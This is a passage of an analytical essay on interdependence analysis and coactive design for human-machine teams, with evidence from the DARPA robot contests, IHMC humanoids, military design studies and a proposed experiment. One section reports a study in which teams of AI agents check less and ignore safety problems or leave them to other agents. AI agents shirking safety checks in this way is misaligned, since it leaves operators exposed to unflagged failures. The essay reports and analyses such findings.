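- the file exactly as the approver saw it, including any ranking, warning or confidence score and the date of each source
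- when each reviewer opened the file, which evidence they opened, and when they decided
- every nomination that someone rejected, sent back or delayed, with the reason
- what investigators later found at the site, including civilian deaths

The review times would largely settle whether Israeli officers typically spent 20 seconds on a name. The file would show whether anything on the screen at Centcom hinted at a school. The rejections matter because an approval rate of, say, 98% could mean either that the nominations are excellent or that commanders are not reading them. Adding nominations with known errors during exercises, and counting how many are approved, would help distinguish between the two.

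Investigators could examine such records in secret and publish only the totals. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposes that legislators question defence officials about AI in targeting and the protections for civilians, and these records would be worth requesting. They may not all exist. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon scrapped a records database when it cut the staff who protect civilians. In February 2024 a Centcom official said publicly that Maven had helped identify targets for strikes on more than 85 sites in Iraq and Syria. Yet according to Airwars, the US military has also said that it has no way of knowing whether it used AI in specific strikes. If so, nobody can reconstruct AI's part in many past strikes, and the comparison that Shabibi could not make for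 Somalia will have to wait until the military starts keeping the logs.

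## Does interdependence analysis lead to better systems?

Johnson and colleagues intended interdependence analysis for designing new systems, so evaluating systems whose designers used it from the start is a fairer test than reanalysing accidents.

### The DARPA robot contests

The best-known track record comes from robotics. From 2013 to 2015, DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a three-stage contest for robots that could help after disasters. Johnson and some of his co-authors competed for the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) and based their system on coactive design.

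| Stage | Work | IHMC's result |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual contest | A simulated robot walks over rough ground, attaches a hose and drives a car | First, with 52 of 60 points (the runner-up had 39) |
| Trials | A real robot attempts eight separate tasks | Second |
| Finals | A real robot attempts eight tasks within an hour | Second, finishing all eight in 50 minutes 26 seconds |

The placings come from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition's *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC) Using Human-Machine Teamwork to Perform Disaster Response* (2017). Twenty-six teams qualified for the virtual contest, and Johnson counts 16 international rivals at the Trials. Haynes, Stager and Stentz report 23 teams at the Finals in *Developing a Robust Disaster Response Robot* (2017).

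DARPA limited communication in the virtual contest to encourage teams to make their robots more autonomous. IHMC accepted a penalty for using more data so that its operator could stay involved. Johnson and colleagues credit coactive design with making the system flexible, saving time in a project that had only nine months, and helping the team recover from trouble. For example, when the car ran off the road on a sharp turn, the jolt moved the robot out of position and its automatic routine for engaging reverse failed. The operator could see what had happened and engaged reverse another way.

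The hose task gives more specific evidence. Over five contest runs, the team used 50 scripts that the operator could preview and correct, and half of them ran without intervention. In an average run, the operator paused scripts nine times to check them and corrected seven actions. Eight scripts still failed, but the team recovered every time.

The operators evidently needed to see and change what the robot was about to do. But nobody ran the same tasks with those controls switched off, so the figures don't show how many points the controls added.

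### Other reasons for winning

The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition also credits its success to factors that have little to do with interdependence. Anyone on the team could try out as an operator, but had to earn full marks reliably over many practice runs and requalify whenever the software changed. The team built extra practice courses with steeper hills and thicker mud. It also wrote its software so that one part could crash and restart without stopping the robot, which the team calls a major reason for its success. The operator's interface crashed during one hose run, and the team still got full marks.

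IHMC earned full marks for walking in all five virtual runs. The operator and robot shared the work, with the operator planning the route and the robot keeping its own balance, but good balancing software would have helped under any design method. IHMC lost eight points, seven of them in the driving task, mostly because it had trouble getting the robot ready to drive.

IHMC's rivals in the DARPA Robotics Challenge had similar ideas. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues collected accounts from teams in the Finals for *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* They found that the leading teams with the same model of robot had automated much the same things. Operators marked targets and could adjust footsteps, while the robots handled balance. The leader of the third-placed team also described an approach like IHMC's, according to The Robot Report. If several teams reached similar designs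 by different routes, interdependence analysis may not explain IHMC's results.

Coactive design did not prevent operator mistakes either. Each of the top six teams in the Finals had a major operator error that led to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task. IHMC's robot fell from cinder blocks on the first day because the team had not realized that a step down needed different walking settings. It fell again on the stairs, partly because of a programming bug.

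Atkeson and colleagues concluded that research on human-robot interaction was the most cost-effective way to improve robots' performance. That supports the priorities of coactive design, but they wanted a very different kind of interface, one that showed the operator as little as possible and offered few options, perhaps just a large green button for "go" and a larger red one for "stop". IHMC had won the virtual contest by offering several ways to do the same job. Both approaches could be right, since people who have practised for months can use options that would confuse a beginner.

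Johnson and colleagues concede that a creative designer could have come up with the same features without coactive design, but they claim that the method makes the process repeatable and supplies criteria for judging each feature.

### Later humanoid robots

IHMC has continued to use the method. In *Authoring and Operating Humanoid Behaviors On the Fly using Coactive Design Principles*, Calvert, Anderson and colleagues (2023) drew interdependence charts for Nadia, a humanoid robot that an operator can teach new tasks while it is running. Their charts add arrows to show which steps supply information to which others.

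In the chart for walking up to a task, two red cells marked missing features. The interface could not preview the robot's whole body at its destination, and it could not calculate whether the robot could reach the object from there. The operator therefore had trouble telling whether the robot was about to walk into a table. The method should expose gaps like this, although engineers who used the interface every day might have noticed this one anyway.

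By 2026 the work had moved to newer robots. In *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots*, Calvert (2026) names three foundations for the software: coactive design, behaviour trees and affordance templates, which are reusable models of objects and the ways a robot can handle them. Calvert also lists observability, predictability and directability among 20 desirable characteristics. The tests include repeated door openings by a robot called Alex in April 2026.

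One laboratory has used the ideas for thirteen years, which shows that its engineers find them helpful. However, the dissertation's hypotheses are about how quickly the robots move and how quickly an operator can create or adapt their behaviours. Success would reflect the whole system, including better robots and vision software, and not only interdependence analysis.

### Two military studies

Students at the US Naval Postgraduate School have applied the method to military systems. Zach (2016), in *Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration Coactive Design*, used it on a planned Marine Corps system in which Marines would work with aerial drones and ground robots, mainly on reconnaissance. Zach, a Marine captain, followed the Corps' six steps for preparing and supervising a mission and produced about two dozen tables, which cover tasks such as entering the mission's details, choosing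 formations and raising maintenance alerts.

Zach derived a list of design requirements from these tables and recommended which capacities to develop first. The tables also showed other ways to do a task if one party could not do its part. Zach left open how many Marines the team should have and which machine should have authority over which. Zach did not build or test the system, whose developers had finished only the initial concept.

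The school chose coactive design for the Marines' project because of the acclaim Johnson had earned in the DARPA contests, so the choice is not independent evidence that the method works.

Drake, Gatlin and colleagues (2022), in *USMC Vertical Takeoff and Landing Aircraft*, studied a mission in which a crewed aircraft, a drone launched from it and a ground control station would work together to find and strike targets. They made 17 tables, for tasks such as planning the mission, launching the drone, observing an area and handing over to another reconnaissance team. They wrote requirements for each task and combined them with a standard systems engineering process.

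This project went further than Zach's by adding an exploratory experiment in a virtual South China Sea. Participants sat at pilot and co-pilot stations, while staff acted as the ground station. The planned measurements covered observability, targeting, susceptibility, mobility and the crew's thinking. Drake and colleagues produced requirements, a system architecture and a conceptual design, but not an aircraft.

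The two projects are good evidence that people outside Johnson's laboratory can learn the method and get requirements from it, but weak evidence that the requirements were better than other methods would have produced. The school could have tested this by having a second group of students use function allocation on the same mission, then comparing what each group's requirements left out.

### Asking experts and practitioners

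Centeio Jorge and colleagues, the Delft researchers who added trust to the table, asked experts about it. They held two interviews with two participants each and a focus group with five, using a search-and-rescue scenario, then looked for common themes in what people said.

The participants thought the table could support decisions and help people and machines communicate about their work. They also pointed to a trade-off between the table's usefulness and the effort of filling it in. Centeio Jorge and colleagues suggest guided conversations to help, and think the finished table could make a team's decisions easier to explain and justify. These responses are encouraging for an early-stage tool, but the participants judged the table, not a system designed with it.

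In the 2025 work on joint activity heuristics, practitioners evaluated technologies instead. Jalaeian and colleagues reviewed 120 articles and wrote a preliminary set of heuristics, which are rules of thumb for judging a design. Eight practitioners used the set on five designs. After revisions, 13 more practitioners, with one to 25 years of experience, each evaluated two technologies. They scored every heuristic from 1 ("clearly violated") to 5 ("clearly applied") and explained their scores.

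The process produced 14 heuristics in five groups: detecting events, making sense of them, adapting, seeing other perspectives, and coordinating. One is that displays should put data in context. For instance, a marathon runner's resting heart rate may keep setting off a hospital alarm. A display that also showed the runner's normal rate would make it clear that the alarm's threshold is wrong for this patient. A radar screen could show an aircraft's current speed and how it has changed.

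Practitioners need far less time for 14 heuristics than for a full set of tables, and can apply the heuristics to an existing product. Jalaeian and colleagues used practitioners' feedback to improve the wording and procedure. They did not test whether operators perform better with designs that score well, which would be the next step.

### Counting how often agents help each other

A designer could also measure interdependence from what a team actually does. *Who is Helping Whom?* looks for it in a record of the team's actions. Suppose agent *j* acts at time *t* and agent *i* acts *k* steps later. The two actions are interdependent if

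add(*aⱼ* at *t*) ⊆ pre(*aᵢ* at *t* + *k*), where *i* ≠ *j*.

The formula means that everything *j*'s action made true (add) is among the conditions for *i*'s action (pre). If one cook puts an onion on an empty counter and another picks it up, the first action created the condition for the second.

The pair counts as constructive only if the onion ends up in a soup that the team serves. Under the rule against loops, the giver cannot get the onion back in the same state, and the receiver cannot have held it in that state before.

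The researchers used the measure in Overcooked, a cooking game in which a person and an AI agent make soup together. They recruited 36 people, five of them for a pilot, and tested four kinds of agent. The study used two kitchens, one where making soup required both players and one where either player could do everything alone.

Teams with more constructive interdependence scored much higher in the kitchen that required cooperation (*r* = 0.81, accounting for about 66% of the variation in scores), but the relationship was weak in the kitchen where cooperation was optional (*r* = 0.19, about 4%). The agents ignored 70% to 98% of people's attempts to start cooperating in the optional kitchen, compared with 37% to 41% in the kitchen that required it.

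*Who is Helping Whom?* concludes that a high score can hide poor cooperation. Given the same result, a sceptic could ask why cooperation is worth pursuing if it barely affects the score. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers also rewarded agents for constructive interdependence during training. The agents cooperated more, but their scores stayed about the same.

This is some evidence against coactive design's claim that optional help often separates great teams from good ones, but one cooking game cannot settle the question. Optional help may be most valuable when something unexpected goes wrong, as happened with IHMC's scripts, and the game had few surprises.

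At a radar screen, the measure would also depend on how the designer defines the goal. If the goal is only that every aircraft has a label, an operator copying a wrong label from the program counts as constructive interdependence. The designer would have to require the labels to be correct, but whether a label is correct is usually unknown until later.

### Who rates the cells, and for how long?

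Much of the method depends on the colours analysts choose for the table. Two analysts could reasonably disagree about whether to rate an operator yellow or orange at classifying aircraft. The firefighters and researchers who tried the Delft version disagreed on the more basic question of whether remote control was joint work or support.

Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that the process is not objective. They expect analysts to keep choosing mechanisms more by judgment than by scientific method. A disagreement may help if it leads the analysts to discover that they had different situations in mind.

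Still, agreement between analysts would be easy to measure. In the aircraft table earlier, 16 of the 27 coloured cells are yellow, six are green, three are red and two are orange. Two analysts who assigned colours at random in those proportions would agree on about 42% of cells, so 60% agreement would be only about 18 percentage points better than chance.

Table size is a harder problem, because the number of cells grows with the square of the number of parties. The seven-row aircraft table has 28 cell positions for two parties and would have 252 for six. IHMC kept its contest tables small by considering only one robot and one operator. Johnson and colleagues reply that the analysis saves effort elsewhere by helping a team avoid building automation it does not need.

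Ratings also go out of date, as IHMC's own work shows. In 2014 Johnson and colleagues wrote that they had not written software to recognize the hose because "it would never be as reliable as the human". In 2023 Nadia's software found objects by printed markers attached to them, and by 2026 Calvert was using general object-recognition software on IHMC's robots. The original decision was sensible for a nine-month contest, but an engineer who still relied on the old rating would have kept giving the operator a job that software could increasingly do.

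The method relies on designers to keep reassessing the table, which takes a lot of work when a supplier updates a model every few months. They could reduce the work by attaching a date and a short test to each important rating. When a new classifier arrived, they would rerun the tests and recolour only the cells whose results had changed. They would also need to check the operator's cells, since people may lose skills they no longer use.

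### When the program is also a team

Giving "the program" a single column keeps a table small, but this is especially risky if the program consists of several AI agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) studied why such teams can behave less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less and were more likely to ignore a problem or leave it to another agent.

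Naming one agent as safety lead helped, and so did having a coordinator publish a safety specification. Giving the agents a group chat or having them criticize each other's work did not reliably help. So naming responsibilities can help when the automated side is a team of agents.

That finding suggests that the table can make overlapping roles look safer than they are. Suppose one agent fuses the radar data, another classifies aircraft and a third checks flight schedules. If all three could detect that a data feed has stopped, a designer might colour them all yellow as supporters and feel reassured by the overlap, but each agent might leave the warning to the others. The table needs an entry that names who must give the warning, along with a test that the warning reaches the operator.

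This remedy partly resembles function allocation because it assigns a duty to one party. The other agents can still help, but the assigned agent remains responsible even when they do. The study did not test interdependence tables, and its remedy may work differently in a team that includes people. An operator who knows that an agent is safety lead might check less.

### A fair comparison with function allocation

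None of this evidence compares designers who used interdependence analysis with similar designers who used function allocation. The Capture the Flag tests of joint activity graphs lacked a comparison of this kind as well. A controlled experiment could supply one, with the radar screen as the task:

- **Design teams:** researchers randomly assign 52 teams of three engineers to the two methods, 26 to each. Every team gets the same classifier, error rates, training time and 40 hours of design work.
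- **A strong rival:** the function allocation teams use the 2000 model of stages and levels, including its questions about workload, skills and reliability. Fitts's list alone would be too easy to beat.
- **Building:** programmers who do not know which method a team used turn its specification into a working screen.
- **Operators:** six trained operators test each screen. If each operator tries four screens in random order, the experiment needs 78 operators.
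- **Surprises:** some sessions include a dead data feed, a late change to the flight schedule, or a hostile aircraft that the program confidently calls harmless. The design teams do not know in advance which problems will occur.
- **An update:** after the first tests, every team gets a better classifier and one day to revise its design.

The main result would be penalty points per 100 aircraft, with the penalties for misses and false alarms fixed beforehand. The researchers should also count how many wrong labels the operators corrected and how many correct labels they changed to wrong ones. They would have to treat each design team as one data point, because six operators using the same team's screen do not provide six independent tests of a method.

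With 26 teams per method, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations between designs, which is a large effect. Detecting an effect half that size would take about four times as many teams. But a method that takes weeks to learn and apply ought to have a fairly large effect.

If the interdependence teams received fewer penalty points, particularly in the sessions with surprises, that would support Johnson and colleagues' claim that the method makes systems more resilient. If their advantage disappeared after the classifier update, outdated ratings would be a serious problem. If the two groups did equally well throughout, designers could reasonably choose whichever method they found quicker.

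A smaller version could start in a classroom. Students at the Naval Postgraduate School already analyse military systems for their degrees, so an instructor could randomly assign half of a class to each method. Independent experts could then list the failures each design would handle, without knowing which method had produced it. This trial would provide little evidence about experienced engineers, but it would cost almost nothing and would show whether the larger experiment was worth running.
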